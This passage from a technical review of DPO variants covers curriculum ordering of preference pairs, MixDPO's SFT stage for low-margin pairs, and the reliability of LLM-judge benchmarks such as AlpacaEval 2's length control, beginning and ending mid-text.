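| All three sets, shuffled | 6.91 | 79.3 | 5.44 | 62.4 |
| Sorted, one run | 7.04 | 77.5 | 5.39 | 67.5 |
| Sorted, three stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 83.2 | 5.36 | 68.2 |
| Sorted, three stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 87.9 | 5.71 | 75.9 |

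Sorting the pairs within a single run had no consistent effect. It lowered Zephyr's win rate by 1.8 points and raised Mistral's by 5.1, a gain that could be noise with only 242 prompts. Updating the reference model between stages helped much more, adding 4.7 and 7.7 points respectively. But the team did not test these updates with shuffled pairs, so the benefit may not depend on the order.

With a fixed reference model, the full curriculum barely improved on training with the best–worst pairs alone. Adding the narrower pairs helped more when the team also updated the reference model.

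The two sorted runs with a fixed reference use the same pairs in the same order. The staged run probably restarts the learning-rate schedule at each stage, which would give the hardest pairs much larger updates. Zephyr's win rate was 5.7 points higher in the staged run, although its MT-Bench score was slightly lower. If the restart explains the higher win rate, small updates on hard pairs are not always an advantage.

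The choice of difficulty score also mattered. When Pattnaik and colleagues ordered the pairs by differences in log-probability under the SFT model, while still updating the reference model, they got win rates of 83.8% and 73.1%. Both were lower than when they ordered the pairs by ratings.

### Sorted against random order

Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues appear to disagree about whether sorting helps, but they compared different sets of pairs.

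| | Gao and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the comparison | easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, easiest 60% of Argilla-7k | all of UltraFeedback |
| Difficulty score | validation loss | rating margin |
| Judge | ArmoRM | GPT-4.1 |
| Result | sorted and shuffled about equal | sorted better than random |

Gao and colleagues had already removed the difficult pairs from both sides of their comparison, so only fairly easy pairs were left to sort.

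Both runs in Pang and colleagues' comparison include the difficult pairs, but sorting puts them at the end. Training lasts one epoch with cosine decay. The 7,387 pairs with a rating margin below 0.5 make up 12% of the data, but if one schedule covers the whole run, they get only about 0.3% of the summed learning rate, so sorting nearly discards them. On the same assumption, the half of the dataset with margins below 1.5 gets about 18%. The two results are therefore compatible, and both could reflect less training on difficult pairs.

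Pang and colleagues show the advantage of sorting in a bar chart of AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B. The DPO baseline in their main comparison is a model that SimPO's developers trained and released. If the chart uses the same model for its random-order run, some of the difference could come from training settings other than the order of the pairs.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. Gao and colleagues cite Kim and Lee, who sorted preference data by prompt length and by attention scores and found no clear benefit. Neither measure reflects how close the two responses are in quality, so the result is only weak evidence about sorting by rating margin or validation loss.

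A curriculum also depends on which model scored the pairs for difficulty. When the 7B model followed a 3B ranking, which Gao and colleagues call a weak-to-strong curriculum, it gained slightly less than it did from its own ranking. A likely reason is that the 3B models put some pairs last that only a larger model can order correctly. The 7B model could have learned from those pairs earlier, while the learning rate was still high.

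### Controlled comparisons on safety data

Kumar and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the same data, with three seeds for each. They started with Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B models with their safety training removed, then used DPO to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Every method used the same number of training steps, except that their own used fewer on Yi.

The team scored difficulty with a text-embedding model. If $\hat y$ is the response the model gives before training, the score is

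$$m = \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_w)\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat y), e(y_l)\big).$$

A high score means the model's own response already resembles the safe one, which makes the pair easy. The table shows harmful response rates averaged over three safety benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) | Yi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Full sort | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
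| Paced sampling, using $c(t)$ | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Curri-DPO (three shuffled buckets, updated reference) | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Staged-Competence (three buckets, paced sampling, updated reference) | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

The full sort is the best evidence here that order itself can help. It lowered the harmful response rate by 3 to 6 points for all three models. The learning-rate confound should also be weaker than in Pang and colleagues' experiment, because training lasted five epochs. The result for Qwen is less certain than for the other two models, because its random-order runs varied widely between seeds.

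The larger gains are harder to attribute to order, because paced sampling draws the hardest pairs much less often and none of the five methods uses the same sampling frequencies in shuffled order. Kumar and colleagues' Staged-Competence applies paced sampling within each bucket and also updates the reference model.

Staged-Competence's margins on test pairs grew to about 2.5 times those of standard DPO, with a jump at each stage boundary. Kumar and colleagues take the jumps as a sign that harder pairs provide new training signal. However, updating the reference model also resets the gradient weights to 0.5, which could speed up margin growth regardless of which pairs came next. The updates alone do not explain the safety results, because Curri-DPO also updates its reference model and did much worse than Staged-Competence on Qwen.

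In a single-seed test on three sizes of Qwen3, Staged-Competence's advantage over random order grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. This seems to conflict with the capacity explanation for filtering, which suggests that larger models should need less protection from difficult pairs.

These results may not apply well to near-ties. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Every pair therefore differs clearly in safety, and a pair is difficult when its unsafe response resembles what the model would have written anyway. The reasons for teaching such pairs late differ from the reasons for delaying pairs whose labels are close to random.

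A more direct test of order comes from outside DPO. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes CurriPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on a sequence of reward models representing different users. A control that shuffled the sequence, but kept the same intermediate reward models and training budget per stage, did worse throughout. Order can therefore matter when everything else is equal, although moving from one user's preferences to another's is a much larger change than moving from wide margins to narrow ones.

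### Losing what the easy pairs taught

When a model is trained in stages, later updates can undo earlier learning. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained with DPO on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. After the second stage, the margin had improved on only 39.3% of held-out helpfulness pairs. Margins fell most on the pairs where they had been widest after the first stage. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high margins at one point tend to have lower ones later. The two stages also taught different qualities, whereas the stages of a difficulty curriculum normally teach the same one.

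Results from machine translation suggest that returning to the easy pairs may help. *CLewR* (2026) compares standard DPO, Curri-DPO and a curriculum with restarts, and treats pairs of very similar translations as hard. When Gemma2-9B translated from English into six Romance languages, its average score on the automatic metric COMET was 85.9 with standard DPO, 85.6 with Curri-DPO and 86.1 with restarts. Compared with standard DPO, Curri-DPO scored lower in five of the six languages, and the curriculum with restarts scored higher in four. All the differences were smaller than one point, and on BLEU, another automatic metric, Curri-DPO ranked slightly ahead of the other two.

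But forgetting does not explain every failure on difficult pairs, because Gao and colleagues' sorted runs still failed when they mixed random pairs into each batch.

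## Training low-margin pairs with supervised fine-tuning

Sorting pairs from easy to hard delays the low-margin pairs but still trains on them with DPO. MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, also changes the loss for these pairs. It runs DPO on the clear pairs, then uses the chosen responses of the low-margin pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The idea is that a near-tie gives little information about which response is better, but the chosen response may still be worth imitating.

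### How MixDPO works

The developer sorts the pairs by rating margin $M$, widest first, and sets a threshold $\tau$. The loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) & \text{if } M \ge \tau, \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) & \text{if } M < \tau. \end{cases}$$

Training starts with a DPO stage, followed by a shorter SFT stage on the low-margin pairs. Pang and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.5 for UltraFeedback, which leaves 7,387 pairs (12%) for SFT. With their batch size of 128, the model gets about 420 DPO updates and then 58 SFT updates.

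These are presumably the exact ties, so MixDPO still runs DPO on pairs half a point apart. Judging by the ratings alone, the "chosen" label on a tied pair is arbitrary, and SFT on the other response would be equally justified.

### What SFT gains and loses

A small SFT step moves the parameters along $g_w$, the gradient of the chosen log-probability. It therefore changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2$ and the rejected one in proportion to $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. The table applies this to the earlier example, with $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ equal to 1 or 5. Each loss has its own step size, so only the signs and the proportions within a row matter.

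| Loss | Responses | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | little in common | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| DPO | similar | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| SFT | little in common | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| SFT | similar | +4 | +5 | −1 |

SFT raises the chosen response's probability, so the pair itself cannot cause likelihood displacement. But SFT also raises the rejected response's probability, and can raise it more when the two responses are similar. An SFT step narrows the gap between the responses exactly when a DPO step would make the chosen response less probable. Narrowing the gap is harmless on a true tie, but it works against the label when the responses really differ in quality.

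An example in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) shows another difference between the losses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the model gives the chosen one a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0 and the third 0.8. The DPO loss is zero, although the model usually produces a response that nobody has rated. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen response has a probability of 1.

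SFT helps only if the chosen response is good. When both responses are poor, DPO teaches the model that one is better than the other, but SFT teaches it to write the chosen one. The rating margin can't be used to screen out these pairs because it measures only the difference between the two ratings, not how high they are. At least 2,000 of the tied pairs in UltraFeedback have low ratings.

In one of the paper's example ties, the question is whether several people can play the game Final Fantasy VI together. The chosen response reads "Answer: True Confidence: 95%", and the rejected one explains the answer in three sentences. Both are rated 7.0. MixDPO would train the model to give the terse answer and ignore the explanation.

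### Benchmark results

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They report two Arena-Hard win rates for each model.

| Model | Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard, first figure (%) | Arena-Hard, second figure (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SFT start | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 4.82 |
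| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | IPO | 5.89 | 11.55 | 20.6 | 32.5 | 6.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 6.77 | 14.04 | 20.2 | 32.5 | 6.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 20.5 | 32.1 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 26.3 | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT start | 2.39 | 1.24 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 4.53 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.14 |
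| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 5.55 |

For Llama, MixDPO beat DPO by 5 points in length-controlled win rate and more than doubled the raw win rate. Five other DPO variants had lower length-controlled win rates than plain DPO. On Arena-Hard, however, Llama did worse with MixDPO than with DPO, by 3.8 and 4.9 points on the two metrics, and six of the nine baselines, including DPO, beat MixDPO on both. This contradicts Pang and colleagues' conclusion that MixDPO consistently outperforms the baselines on all three benchmarks.

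MixDPO's raw win rate also calls for some caution. It is 22 points above its length-controlled win rate, compared with a gap of 7 points for DPO, which suggests that MixDPO's answers are much longer. The raw win rate's reported standard error, 0.92 points, is only about half what would be expected from 805 questions at a win rate of 36.65%.

The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 results in three other settings, with the length-controlled win rate before the raw one.

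| Setting | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | Selective DPO (%) | MixDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.38 / 3.60 | 2.28 / 3.11 | 3.12 / 5.59 | 3.45 / 5.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-7k | 2.90 / 12.17 | 7.07 / 5.84 | 3.59 / 5.22 | 9.23 / 20.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.53 / 20.25 | 24.68 / 22.73 | 3.25 / 1.12 | 29.47 / 25.59 |

MixDPO had the highest length-controlled win rate each time, but on Qwen its lead over Selective DPO was too small to be meaningful. For the instruct model, the margins came from GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Using the dataset's original reward-model scores instead gave almost the same length-controlled win rate, 29.02%, and a higher raw win rate, 28.01%.

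MixDPO did not damage other abilities. For Llama, it averaged 62.8% across six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.1% for DPO. For Mistral, it averaged 59.0%, compared with 56.8%. More than half of the Mistral difference comes from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where DPO lowered the score from 38.5% to 30.5% and MixDPO left it unchanged. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a percent, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points. MixDPO also used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ for Mistral, a fifth of the rate for Llama, and a low rate by itself helps preserve what a model has already learned.

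### How much the SFT stage adds

To isolate the SFT stage, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage on the sorted clear pairs and compared three ways of handling the remaining ties:

- continue with DPO on the ties
- discard the ties and stop training
- train on their chosen responses with SFT, as in MixDPO

They show the results in a bar chart and report that SFT gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than discarding the ties, without a substantial loss in raw win rate.

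This is the most direct evidence for MixDPO's central idea, but it also limits how much of the improvement can be attributed to SFT. If the SFT stage did not raise the raw win rate, then the rise from 16.77% to 36.65% must come from sorting the pairs and dropping the ties, or from training settings that differ from those of the DPO baseline. A higher length-controlled win rate with an unchanged raw one could also mean that SFT mainly shortened the answers. DPO often makes answers longer, and a short SFT stage might bring them back towards the length of the responses in the dataset. The paper's result tables do not include answer lengths, which would help to test this.

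The visible effect of such a short stage is surprising. If one cosine schedule covers the whole run, the 58 SFT updates use about 1% of the peak learning rate on average and should hardly change the model. The schedule may instead restart for the SFT stage. In that case, the run that discards the ties gets less training, and a fair comparison would give it 58 SFT updates on chosen responses from clear pairs.

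That control would also show whether the ties matter, or whether any brief SFT after DPO has the same effect. Another useful test would be SFT on the rejected responses from the same ties. They have the same ratings as the chosen ones, so they should work about as well.

The team also replaced DPO with IPO in the first stage, and the mixed method again did better than the original. But the mixed method adds both sorting and SFT, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

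### A narrow threshold

MixDPO's gain depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

| Threshold | Pairs used for SFT | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | none | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| 0.5 | 7,387 (12%) | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| 1.0 | 18,653 (31%) | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| 1.5 | 30,653 (50%) | 3.80 | 2.61 |

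At a threshold of 1.5, the model's length-controlled win rate is no better than before preference training, and its raw win rate is far below the 10.19% it had then. Pang and colleagues conclude that moderate exposure to difficult pairs balances informativeness against overfitting. But the best threshold was the lowest one they tried, and because ratings come in half-point steps, no lower threshold would select a smaller set of pairs.

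Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 moves 11,266 pairs from DPO to SFT, presumably those whose scores differ by exactly half a point. The length-controlled win rate then falls by more than half. This may be because even a half-point margin gives DPO a useful comparison, which SFT does not use. If so, the result supports keeping most low-margin pairs in DPO.

The other possibility is that SFT itself does the damage, and that a longer SFT stage does more. Under a single cosine schedule, the SFT stage's share of the summed learning rate rises from 0.3% to 4.5% and then 18% across the three thresholds. Selective DPO provides a comparison because it runs DPO on the easier half of UltraFeedback and discards the rest. In Pang and colleagues' tests, it reached 8.85% after length control and 30.43% raw. MixDPO with a threshold of 1.5 also runs DPO on about half the pairs but uses the others for SFT,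 and it reached only 3.80% and 2.61%, respectively. The comparison is loose because the two methods rank pairs differently, but it suggests that discarding the harder half is much better than using it for SFT.

Errors in the ratings can therefore matter a great deal. To test their effect, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the ranking with the next-hardest tenth. Most of the exact ties then went to DPO, and SFT got mainly pairs rated half a point apart. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%, and the raw win rate fell from 36.65% to 30.31%.

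They describe this result as comparable to the baselines and take it as a sign of robustness. After length control, however, it is slightly below plain DPO, so swapping two neighbouring tenths removed the whole advantage. The swapped pairs differ by only about half a point in rating margin, and GPT-4's overall ratings could easily be off by that much. But ordinary rating errors would move only some of these pairs across the threshold, so this test is probably harsher than real noise.

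### An SFT term on every pair

Instead of switching between losses, a developer can add an SFT term to DPO for every pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

This keeps the comparison and gives the chosen response an extra push. If the SFT loss is an average over $T$ tokens, a small step lowers the chosen response's probability only when

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{T\beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})}\right)\|g_w\|^2.$$

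With $\beta = 0.01$, a response of 200 tokens and an implicit margin of zero, the factor in brackets is $1+\lambda$. A weight of 0.03 therefore raises the threshold for displacement by 3%, and a weight of 0.5 raises it by 50%. DPOP's penalty multiplies the threshold by six at $\lambda = 5$, but only on pairs where the chosen response's probability has already fallen.

On Llama-3-8B, Pang and colleagues compared MixDPO with other remedies for displacement, including Cal-DPO, which adjusts the scale of the implicit rewards, and CHES filtering, which removes pairs whose responses the model represents too similarly. They also tried SFT alone on all of UltraFeedback.

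| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT start | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPOP | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| CHES filtering, 50% of pairs kept | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| CHES filtering, 90% of pairs kept | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 0.27 | 1.74 |
| SFT on chosen and rejected responses | 0.19 | 1.24 |
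| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

Every remedy except MixDPO did worse than plain DPO. If displacement were the main obstacle on UltraFeedback, at least some of the others should have helped. The results fit Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, although poor tuning could also explain them.

SFT alone made Llama far worse. SFT on the chosen responses raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate slightly, from 2.39% to 2.86%. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poorly suited to full SFT because the dataset's makers collected them for comparisons. But the chosen responses in the ties come from the same dataset, so this explanation makes it harder to understand why MixDPO's SFT stage helps. Part of the reason may be that MixDPO uses about an eighth of the responses and probably a much lower learning rate.

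An SFT term can do better when its weight is tuned. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on Llama-3-8B. They stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. Their judge was an older GPT-4 model, so these scores are not comparable with Pang and colleagues'.

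Because Yuan, Yu and colleagues chose the weight by its AlpacaEval 2 score, the gain of 1.8 points is probably a little too high. By the calculation above, such a small weight would barely affect displacement at $\beta = 0.01$, so the benefit may have another cause. Still, the experiment suggests that adding SFT to DPO need not cause the large drop seen in Pang and colleagues' version. The hyperparameter tables in their paper do not list the weight they used.

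Yuan, Yu and colleagues got a larger gain with HyPO, which keeps the comparison between the two responses but changes the reference model's role. When the reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, DPO reduces the pair's weight as soon as the trained model improves on the reference, even if the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs, and it reached 28.8% with length control and 28.5% without.

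### Whether the baselines had equal tuning

Pang and colleagues did not tune all the methods equally in their main comparison. They tested several learning rates for MixDPO and picked the best for each model. For the baselines, they used models that SimPO's developers had trained and released. Those developers had also tuned their models, but with a different judge. The released DPO model also differs from MixDPO in more than the sorting and the SFT stage.

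The Argilla-7k experiment is fairer because it trained all four methods for two epochs at each of five learning rates, and $10^{-6}$ was best for every method. MixDPO beat SimPO by 2.2 points after length control and DPO by 6.3 points. Its lead was smallest on Qwen, where all methods used one learning rate taken from Selective DPO. A shared learning rate isn't necessarily fair either, because losses with different scales may need different rates.

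The results for Selective DPO raise more doubt. Gao and colleagues reported that it clearly beat DPO on Llama and Mistral after length control, while Pang and colleagues found it slightly worse than DPO on both. The change of judge could explain some of this difference. It is less likely to explain the result for the instruct model, where Selective DPO lost almost 99% of its comparisons while DPO on the same data won a fifth. That run probably failed, and if so, it provides little evidence about filtering.

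Unequal settings also affect the comparison of difficulty measures. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.75% when Pang and colleagues sorted pairs by embedding distance instead of rating margin, and 7.05% when they used the explicit reward margin. They blame the reward model for the lower result, but both runs used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate for the rating margin, so the ratings may not be a better guide to difficulty.

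### Other methods that treat low-margin pairs differently

MixDPO was not the first method to split pairs between two kinds of training. Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, run DPO on clear pairs and then use the prompts of the others for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most often used in RLHF. Their method, MPO, works as follows:

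1. The SFT model writes two new responses to every prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the pair goes into a DPO dataset. Otherwise, only the prompt is kept.
3. After DPO, the model writes fresh responses to the kept prompts, and PPO trains it on their reward scores, with the DPO model as the reference model.

MPO discards both responses in a low-margin pair, whereas MixDPO keeps the chosen one. The prompt can still be useful when neither response is, because the model may write better responses to it later. Reusing the prompt this way requires a reward model and a training stage that takes much more compute.

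Gou and Nguyen trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, where a threshold of 2 gave about 20,000 clear pairs and 60,000 difficult prompts. DPO earned a mean reward of 1.907 on the clear pairs alone, slightly more than the 1.859 it earned on all 80,000 pairs. PPO, by contrast, did best with all the prompts. The full method, MPO, reached 2.80, compared with 2.51 for PPO alone. These scores come from the reward model that PPO trained against, but human evaluators also favoured MPO, preferring it 62.0% of the time and PPO 18.7% on 50 prompts about helpfulness.

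Gou and Nguyen also tried running PPO before DPO, which lowered the reward from 2.80 to 2.32. They attribute the drop to the loss of the curriculum. But when they used the SFT model as the reference for PPO, running DPO first scored 1.92 and running PPO first scored 1.88. The order mattered only when the second stage also used an updated reference model, much as in the Curri-DPO experiments.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, avoid a hard switch. They multiply the DPO loss by two weights and add an SFT-like term for some of the chosen responses. One weight falls as the model learns a pair, and the other depends on the rating or reward scores $s_w$ and $s_l$:

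$$w_{\text{qual}} = \sigma\big(\eta\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. Peng and colleagues describe this weight as a way to filter out ambiguous pairs, but its value for an exact tie is 0.5, and it cannot exceed 1 for any pair. A tie therefore keeps at least half the weight of the clearest pair, before the adjustment for what the model has learned.

*Uni-DPO* applies its SFT-like term only to chosen responses that are high-quality and that the model does not yet fit well. Suppose both responses score 9 in one pair and 3 in another, and the model has learned neither pair. Uni-DPO would reduce the weight of both comparisons but encourage imitation only in the first pair, provided that 9 counts as high quality and 3 does not. MixDPO would use both chosen responses for SFT, including the poor one.

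## What LLM-judge benchmarks can show about these methods

How much a difference between two methods means on an LLM-judge benchmark depends on the scoring rule, the judge and the number of questions.

### From judgements to scores

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple English instructions. For each one, the judge receives the trained model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's in random order and gives a probability that the trained model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as GPT-4 Turbo would score about 50%.

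Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 500 of the harder prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Most of the prompts are technical problems. The judge writes its own solution first, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. A Bradley-Terry model converts the 1,000 judgements into a win rate, counting large losses more than narrow ones. Pang and colleagues give two Arena-Hard figures for each model, and the second is probably the first plus half the ties.

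MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer without seeing a competing one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that such grading can miss subtle differences between answers and that the scores may shift when the judge changes. In the *SimPO* paper, the Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO scores 7.7 with GPT-4 as the judge and 6.5 with GPT-4 Turbo.

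To test how well the benchmarks separate 20 leading models, Li and colleagues calculated the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. It was 22.6% on MT-Bench, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Small MT-Bench gains, such as the 0.3 points that Selective DPO added for Llama, are therefore weak evidence.

### How length control works

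LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model. In simplified notation, the predicted probability of a win on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(a + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + b\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the model's general strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, $\Delta L$ is the length difference between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict, and the $\tanh$ function limits the effect of extreme differences. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty $\gamma_x$, which the team estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled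 win rate.

Suppose that $a + b\gamma_x$ is −1.5 on every instruction, that $\phi$ is 1, and that the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The length term adds 0.76, so the raw win rate is 32%. Without it, the win rate is 18%.

Controlling for length removes much of the advantage that longer answers have. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

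AlpacaEval's length-corrected score can still be misleading. Under an early version, cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and regularising $\phi$ reduced the inflated score only to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, but AlpacaEval does not check for them. If a model nearly always writes longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo, the corrected score is an extrapolation.

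### Length in Selective DPO and MixDPO

When the judge favours length, a raw win rate far above the length-controlled one suggests that the model's answers are longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Odds measure this gap more fairly than percentage points because the length correction works on log-odds. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B from Gao and colleagues and from Pang and colleagues. "Ratio" is the raw odds of winning divided by the length-controlled odds.

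| Method | Gao: length-controlled (%) | Gao: raw (%) | Gao: ratio | Pang: length-controlled (%) | Pang: raw (%) | Pang: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT start | 6.2 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 3.73 | 10.19 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 9.37 | 16.77 | 1.9 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 0.9 | 6.77 | 14.04 | 2.2 |
| Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 1.0 | 8.85 | 30.43 | 4.5 |
| MixDPO | – | – | – | 14.42 | 36.65 | 3.4 |

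Selective DPO has the highest ratio in both papers, which fits Gao and colleagues' acknowledgement that it tends to favour longer responses. Pang and colleagues say that MixDPO's SFT stage counteracts overly long responses. MixDPO's ratio is lower than Selective DPO's but well above DPO's, so the SFT stage may shorten responses, but not to the length of ordinary DPO's.

The ratio also depends on the judge and the answers being judged. The same DPO model has a ratio of 0.8 in one paper and 1.9 in the other, so only ratios from the same paper are comparable.

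### Why scores do not transfer between papers

Gao and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% for DPO on Llama-3-8B, while Pang and colleagues report 9.37%. Different training is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues' figure and the model that Pang and colleagues tested both come from SimPO's developers. The obvious difference is the judge, which was GPT-4.1 for Pang and colleagues and GPT-4 Turbo for the SimPO paper.

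However, the raw win rates are almost equal, at 15.5% and 16.77%, so GPT-4.1 was not simply stricter with this model. Nearly all the disagreement appears after length control. GPT-4.1 may respond differently to length, or the difficulty estimates may not suit it if they came from another judge's verdicts. The answers may also have differed, because SimPO's developers sampled theirs at a temperature of 0.9, chosen by a search with DPO, and other settings could produce longer or shorter text. Having GPT-4 Turbo judge Pang and colleagues' answers would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the judge.

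The ranking of the methods also changes, with SimPO scoring 3.8 points above DPO in the first paper and 2.6 points below it in the second.

For Selective DPO, the length-controlled win rates are 24.9% and 8.85%. Differences in training could explain part of this gap, because Pang and colleagues trained their own version using Gao and colleagues' published difficulty scores. But the raw results for Llama agree fairly well, with Selective DPO beating DPO by 10 points in one paper and 14 in the other. On Mistral-7B, however, its raw lead over DPO is 16 points in Gao and colleagues' paper and less than one in Pang and colleagues'.

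Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate of 3.25% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct probably comes from a failed run, since DPO scored 19.53% with the same judge. That DPO score is less than half the 40.3% that the SimPO paper reports for DPO.

### Judge bias and agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It was much less reliable when the two answers were close in quality. When the same model wrote both answers to each question, GPT-4's verdict stayed consistent after the answers were swapped only 65% of the time. Randomising the order of the answers turns this position bias into noise, which averages out over many questions.

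LLM judges' errors on maths matter more for this dispute, because many difficult pairs involve maths. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements on maths questions. When it was given a reference solution, the number fell to three.

The choice of judge affects models' rankings as well as their scores. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard rankings with those from Chatbot Arena votes. The rank correlation was 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama-3-70B. Combining the two best judges raised it to 96.5%.

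A high correlation across a leaderboard does not guarantee that a benchmark can rank models of similar quality. Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena for 38 models of widely varying quality. The correlation was 0.92 among the 20 leading models that Li and colleagues examined. Variants of one model trained on the same data are usually closer in quality than those leading models are.

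Benchmark gains can also be much larger than gains with human voters. Training with SimPO raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 51.1% to 72.4%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, the model rose only from 36th place to 25th.

These comparisons with human votes date from 2024 and do not cover GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. More recent work suggests that the biases persist. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images and text, and found that they still favoured their own outputs and were more vulnerable to padding than to changes in answer order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which self-preference did not correlate strongly with a judge's capability, so a stronger judge may be no more impartial.

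### Sampling error

Even an unbiased judge sees only a sample of possible questions. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

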